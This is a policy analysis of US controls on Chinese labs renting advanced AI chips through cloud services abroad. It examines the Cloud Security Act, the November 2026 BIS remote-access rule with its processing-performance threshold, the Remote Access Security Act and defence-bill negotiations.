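The China Select Committee's April 2026 investigation concluded that China could not field a competitive AI industry without four things it gets from abroad: chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory, capabilities taken from American models, and restricted chips accessed through cloud services in third countries. Because this conclusion covers all four together, it does not show how much renting chips through the cloud contributes.

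The Business Times reported on 26 November 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. Such a complete cut-off may not happen, but the forecast suggests that at least one leading Chinese lab relies heavily on computers abroad.

Rental prices also offer evidence that Chinese customers had been a noticeable part of the market, but it is weak because prices move for other reasons too. The cost of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Commerce issued its rule on remote access between those dates, and Asian data centres began approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

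Chan attributed Chinese labs' shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A lab that cannot afford a large cluster would stay behind even if it could rent chips without restrictions.

The evidence of military use is weaker than the evidence of commercial AI use. The NSF letter names military institutions, but the committee did not show that they had used the machines. The think-tank research behind the January letter to Lutnick includes a report on the Chinese military using DeepSeek, a finished model, for non-combat duties. Introl describes no military purpose for INF Tech's rental.

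At the April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, argued more broadly that AI would transform every industry and battlefield, and that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would likely win (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). On this view, commercial progress is itself the concern, whether or not a rented cluster can be traced to a weapons programme.

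Much of the disagreement is about whether the United States should aim only to stop military work or to slow Chinese frontier AI as a whole. If the aim is only to stop military work, BIS's end-use controls already cover providers that know about it, though providers often don't know. A general licence requirement for Chinese customers makes more sense if the aim is broader. The committee argues for both aims, but its evidence better supports the broader one.

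Critics of licensing can reply that Chinese labs would switch to Chinese chips, but the committee thinks they could not do so easily. In *Moolenaar: U.S. Winning the AI Race Against Weak Chinese Chip Sector* (2025), it argued that Huawei was far behind and that its flagship chip had apparently been made in Taiwan and South Korea. That assessment is a year old, and licensing would give Chinese labs another reason to buy from Huawei. The labs can also use computing power more efficiently. The Business Times reports that Z.AI released a model in November with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that a new design lets it match models three or four times larger.

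A Commerce official told ChinaTechNews that existing regulations put all AI chips shipped abroad under BIS's jurisdiction. If that is right, a licence requirement could apply to Nvidia chips at a provider in Malaysia or Japan, and a Chinese lab could not avoid it just by switching away from American cloud companies. The lab would need a provider that used other chips or was willing to break the rules.

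Licensing would probably delay Chinese labs more than stop them. The delay could matter. Chan put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at several months or more, and Moonshot's forecast implies at least another six months between its releases. But Z.AI is also behind schedule, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, so chip controls don't explain every delay.

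Providers bear some of the costs. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (CM Trade Law, 2026) warned that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work. Data centres that lose Chinese customers may find others, as the Asian operators are trying to do, but perhaps at lower prices.

Another risk is losing the ability to monitor Chinese customers. A cloud provider can sometimes see who is renting its chips and how much they use, but not after a lab moves to Huawei chips or smuggled servers. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some customers where they can be monitored, but only if providers find out who their customers are and can tell the government.

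### The Cloud Security Act

Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed the Cloud Security Act to make that kind of reporting easier. They announced the bill, H.R. 9546, on 26 June 2026, though the official record says it was introduced on 30 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026). The House referred it to its Judiciary Committee.

American privacy law generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government. The bill would add exceptions that let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that companies now face legal risk if they report suspicious behaviour, even when they believe a foreign adversary is exploiting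 their service.

In the same release, Moolenaar described the bill differently, saying it would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying the identity of their users. That matches an earlier draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated 11 January. The draft would have made American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and inform intelligence agencies when an entity linked to certain foreign governments or companies was using their service. It would also have banned such customers if Commerce found they were using the service for malicious cyber activity.

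The version introduced in June removed these duties and instead allowed reporting. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) nevertheless described the bill as requiring identity checks, probably because the article was based on the draft.

The draft resembled a know-your-customer rule that the Commerce Department had proposed in January 2024. That rule would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and tell Commerce when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let Commerce restrict accounts linked to particular people or countries. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers rather than ECRA, so it did not depend on treating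 a rental as an export. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

| | Cloud Security Act | 2024 know-your-customer proposal | Licensing of remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on providers | None; they may report | Verify foreign customers and report some AI training | Get a licence where BIS requires one |
| What the government learns | Whatever suspicions providers choose to share | Which foreign customers are training certain large models | Who is applying, and for what stated use |
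| What it prevents | Nothing directly | Use by customers whom Commerce restricts | Rentals without a required licence |
| INF Tech's chips in Indonesia | Probably outside its reach | Outside, unless the provider was reselling an American service | Within reach if BIS writes a rule |

The Cloud Security Act is the lightest of the three, and it fits the documented cases poorly because it removes an obstacle in American law that data centres in Indonesia or Malaysia mostly do not face. It would be more useful in cases where customers rent from the large American cloud providers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes a $600 billion market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, so reports from those companies could reveal a good deal. But when the bill was introduced, renting chips to a Chinese lab was usually lawful, so a provider might reasonably have been unsure what counted as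 misuse.

Identity checks would reveal more because they would not depend on a provider becoming suspicious first. They could still miss a Chinese customer that rents through a company registered elsewhere. Licensing could prevent a rental outright. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the new power could also change how BIS treats remote use of chip-design software and AI models.

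A licensing system also needs reliable identity checks, because a provider must know that a customer is Chinese to know that it needs a licence. This can be hard even for the government to establish. American investigators, for example, have spent more than a year examining who owns Megaspeed.

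## The November 2026 Commerce rule and the defence bill

BIS acted before Congress did. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency takes comments (in this case until 19 January 2027) and decides whether to change the text. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, but it does not make renting a chip an export.

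### How the licence requirement works

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it could approve some.

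The rule covers what BIS calls "direct or indirect access", so a Chinese lab cannot avoid it just by renting through a reseller. Chip exporters and data centres must also investigate their customers, including whether they have any indirect Chinese owners.

Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of how much calculation a chip can do. The technical notes to the chip controls define it as:

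TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. The bit length is the number of binary digits used for each number. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, so TPP is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. Faster speeds that depend on skipping zeros do not count, and a chip rated at several bit lengths gets the highest of its scores. A group of chips is scored by adding up their individual scores, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

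Nvidia's published speeds give these results:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

The threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to just under 758 H100s, which score 15,832 each. Three standard GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, would pass it. INF Tech's 2,300 rented Blackwell chips would total about 83 million at the B200's score, nearly seven times the threshold.

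A cluster just under the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, though that model is now two years old. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 put the training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as the H100. At the same efficiency, 757 such chips would take about five months.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese lab could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies. This arrangement would suit running a finished model better than training one, because separate sites can answer separate users, whereas chips training one model must constantly exchange data.

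It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing supplied to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating their Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's, which suggests a combined total. But the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing supplied to "an entity". If the limit applied to each customer separately, one data centre could serve ten Chinese labs with 700 H100s each.

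The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could spare Chinese retailers and social media companies considerable disruption, but its limits will be hard to enforce. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model, and a provider may not be able to tell which a customer is doing.

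### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a country licence, but the exemption does not extend to section 744.24, which still applies if the data centre will supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

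BIS chose the five countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would be diverted. *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At very roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and cooling power, that would be about a million chips, well above the China Select Committee's highest estimate.

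Part of the article's evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The article concedes that the category includes ordinary servers, but argues that average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 point to AI machines. This is evidence of smuggling, which the country licences address more directly than the remote-access control does.

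BIS used the same document to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after saying it would not enforce the rule. The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which lets the agency control some chips made abroad with American technology. Section 744.24 depends on that kind of reach because many of the transactions it covers happen entirely outside the United States.

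### Controlling the chip instead of the rental

McCormick said in 2025 that BIS had no authority to license remote access. If he was right, it is unclear how BIS could issue this rule without a new law.

BIS did so by adding to its existing end-use controls rather than regulating the rental itself. Under Section 744.24, supplying Chinese companies with computing power is now an end use that triggers a licence requirement. The company moving or transferring the chip needs the licence. The rule's text does not treat remote access as an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says it does. Wiley reads the rule as materially narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing, but not entirely overturning it.

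The method also works for some chips that are already abroad, because an in-country transfer includes a change of end use. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese lab above the threshold, BIS can treat the change as a transfer, even if the chips have not moved. Under the rule, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this duty applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

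McCormick was right in a narrow sense, since BIS still does not claim a general power to license access. But he understated what BIS could do with the powers it had.

### The four arrangements under the new rule

Shipping the server to Shanghai, or to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, still needs a licence.

BIS wrote the rule for cases like that of the Malaysian company that rents a server to a Chinese lab. Shipping the server to Malaysia now requires a licence because of the destination. Section 744.24 may also require one, depending on how much computing power the data centre already rents to Chinese companies. A typical server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, about 1 per cent of the threshold, so renting out one server would not trigger the control. Adding the server would trigger it if the same site already rented 757 H100s to Chinese companies. Japan is not one of the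 five countries, so usually only the section 744.24 test would apply there.

The control still appears not to cover the server in Virginia. BIS describes it as covering data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and renting out a server that stays in Virginia is none of these. Nanos and colleagues agree that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The older limits on knowingly helping with weapons or military intelligence still apply.

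The rule is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese labs, yet a lab that loses its cluster in Johor could legally rent one in Virginia, if an American provider would accept it as a customer. The American government could monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but no general rule requires the provider to disclose who its customers are.

### Existing services and past deployments

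Under the rule, operators whose chips were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

That threat differs from an ordinary penalty. If the chips stay in place and the customer and the work don't change, it is hard to say what has been exported or transferred. BIS may have chosen the threat for that reason, though it may also have wanted to make the transition easier for operators. Either way, a data centre that needs new chips and replacement parts would have good reason to comply.

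BIS also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster call "contestable", about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. BIS's own cloud opinions give good reason to doubt those claims. BIS also described section 744.24 as a "new" control, which is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that the same conduct already needed a licence.

BIS could find some support in the wording of its 2023 control, which covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. It might argue that a server bought to fill a Chinese lab's contract was always "for" that lab. But the example BIS gave was a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider, which would operate the machines, not a customer of someone else's cloud.

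BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, let law-abiding data centre operators keep running their chips, but only "until further notice", and it did not say that every earlier purchase had been lawful. Companies that served large Chinese customers may therefore still face investigations.

### What a statute would add

The clearest benefit of the Remote Access Security Act would be that BIS could require a licence for the Virginia rental, and for a service that continues abroad with no new shipment or change of use. The House version would also let BIS regulate remote use of other products, such as chip-design software. BIS could probably lower the 12,000,000 threshold without Congress, so the need to cover smaller rentals abroad is a weaker argument for the bill.

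A statute would make the legal authority more durable, but not necessarily the controls. Under the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could still amend or withdraw its rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it decided not to enforce four months after publishing it. The Act would mainly protect the rule against arguments that BIS had stretched the meaning of "transfer" too far. ECRA's limits on judicial review already make such arguments hard to bring, though a company could raise them in its defence if BIS tried to punish it.

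The bill would also make the penalties fit the conduct better. ECRA already allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation, and a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can seek these penalties when someone ships or transfers chips without a licence required by section 744.24. The bill would make providing or using unlicensed access a violation in itself, so BIS would not have to find a shipment or a change of use first. BIS could then pursue the Chinese customer as well as the data centre, although collecting a fine in China would be harder.

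### The politics of the rule

In its press release, BIS (2026) was unusually explicit about who was behind the rule, saying that the National Security Council and the Treasury had both ordered it and drafted it. BIS still issued the rule under its own authority, so the attribution probably has no legal effect. But it suggests that the White House had taken charge of an issue on which Congress was criticising Commerce. BIS may also have been distancing itself from a text it had not written.

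The rule's timing suggests a link to the controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was already completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. The controversy more likely affected the rule's timing than its content.

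Nanos and colleagues write that Huang was "back in the chair" by 4 December. He also faced a Senate hearing on Nvidia. They describe Congress's treatment of him as the kind of public shaming that other large technology companies had received, and the first for a chip company.

Moolenaar welcomed the rule on the day of its release, calling it "an important step" and saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His statement did not mention the Remote Access Security Act or the server in Virginia.

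Companies reacted before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of that business may only be waiting for licences, but the total suggests companies are treating the rule as a serious barrier despite its legal gaps.

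### The defence bill

In early December, lawmakers were discussing whether to add three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) described Congress as still weighing the controls on 3 December. One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, reportedly contained remote-access language backed by McCormick.

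Brian Mast's original AI Overwatch Act, introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. Adding remote access to the bill makes some sense, because a Chinese lab that Congress stopped from buying chips could otherwise try to rent them. But it also ties the remote access measure, which passed the House easily, to limits on the president's control over chip sales, which President Trump may be less willing to sign.

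If the language survives, its wording will matter. McCormick's bill, S. 3519, would let BIS regulate a Beijing lab's rental of AI chips located in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover. The bill names only four countries, but BIS could keep using section 744.24 for companies from the other countries in Group D:5.

The "has demonstrated" test for risk in McCormick's bill could be an obstacle. In the November rule, BIS justified its controls by saying that advanced models "could threaten" national security. That reasoning is close to the House bill's "could pose" standard but may not satisfy McCormick's, and there is little public evidence that rented chips have caused harm.

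The new power could also give a company grounds to challenge the rule BIS has already issued. The company could argue that Congress would not have granted authority over remote access if BIS already had it. The argument would not be very strong, because section 744.24 controls shipments and transfers, not access itself. Negotiators could weaken it further by adding a sentence saying that the new power does not limit BIS's existing ones.
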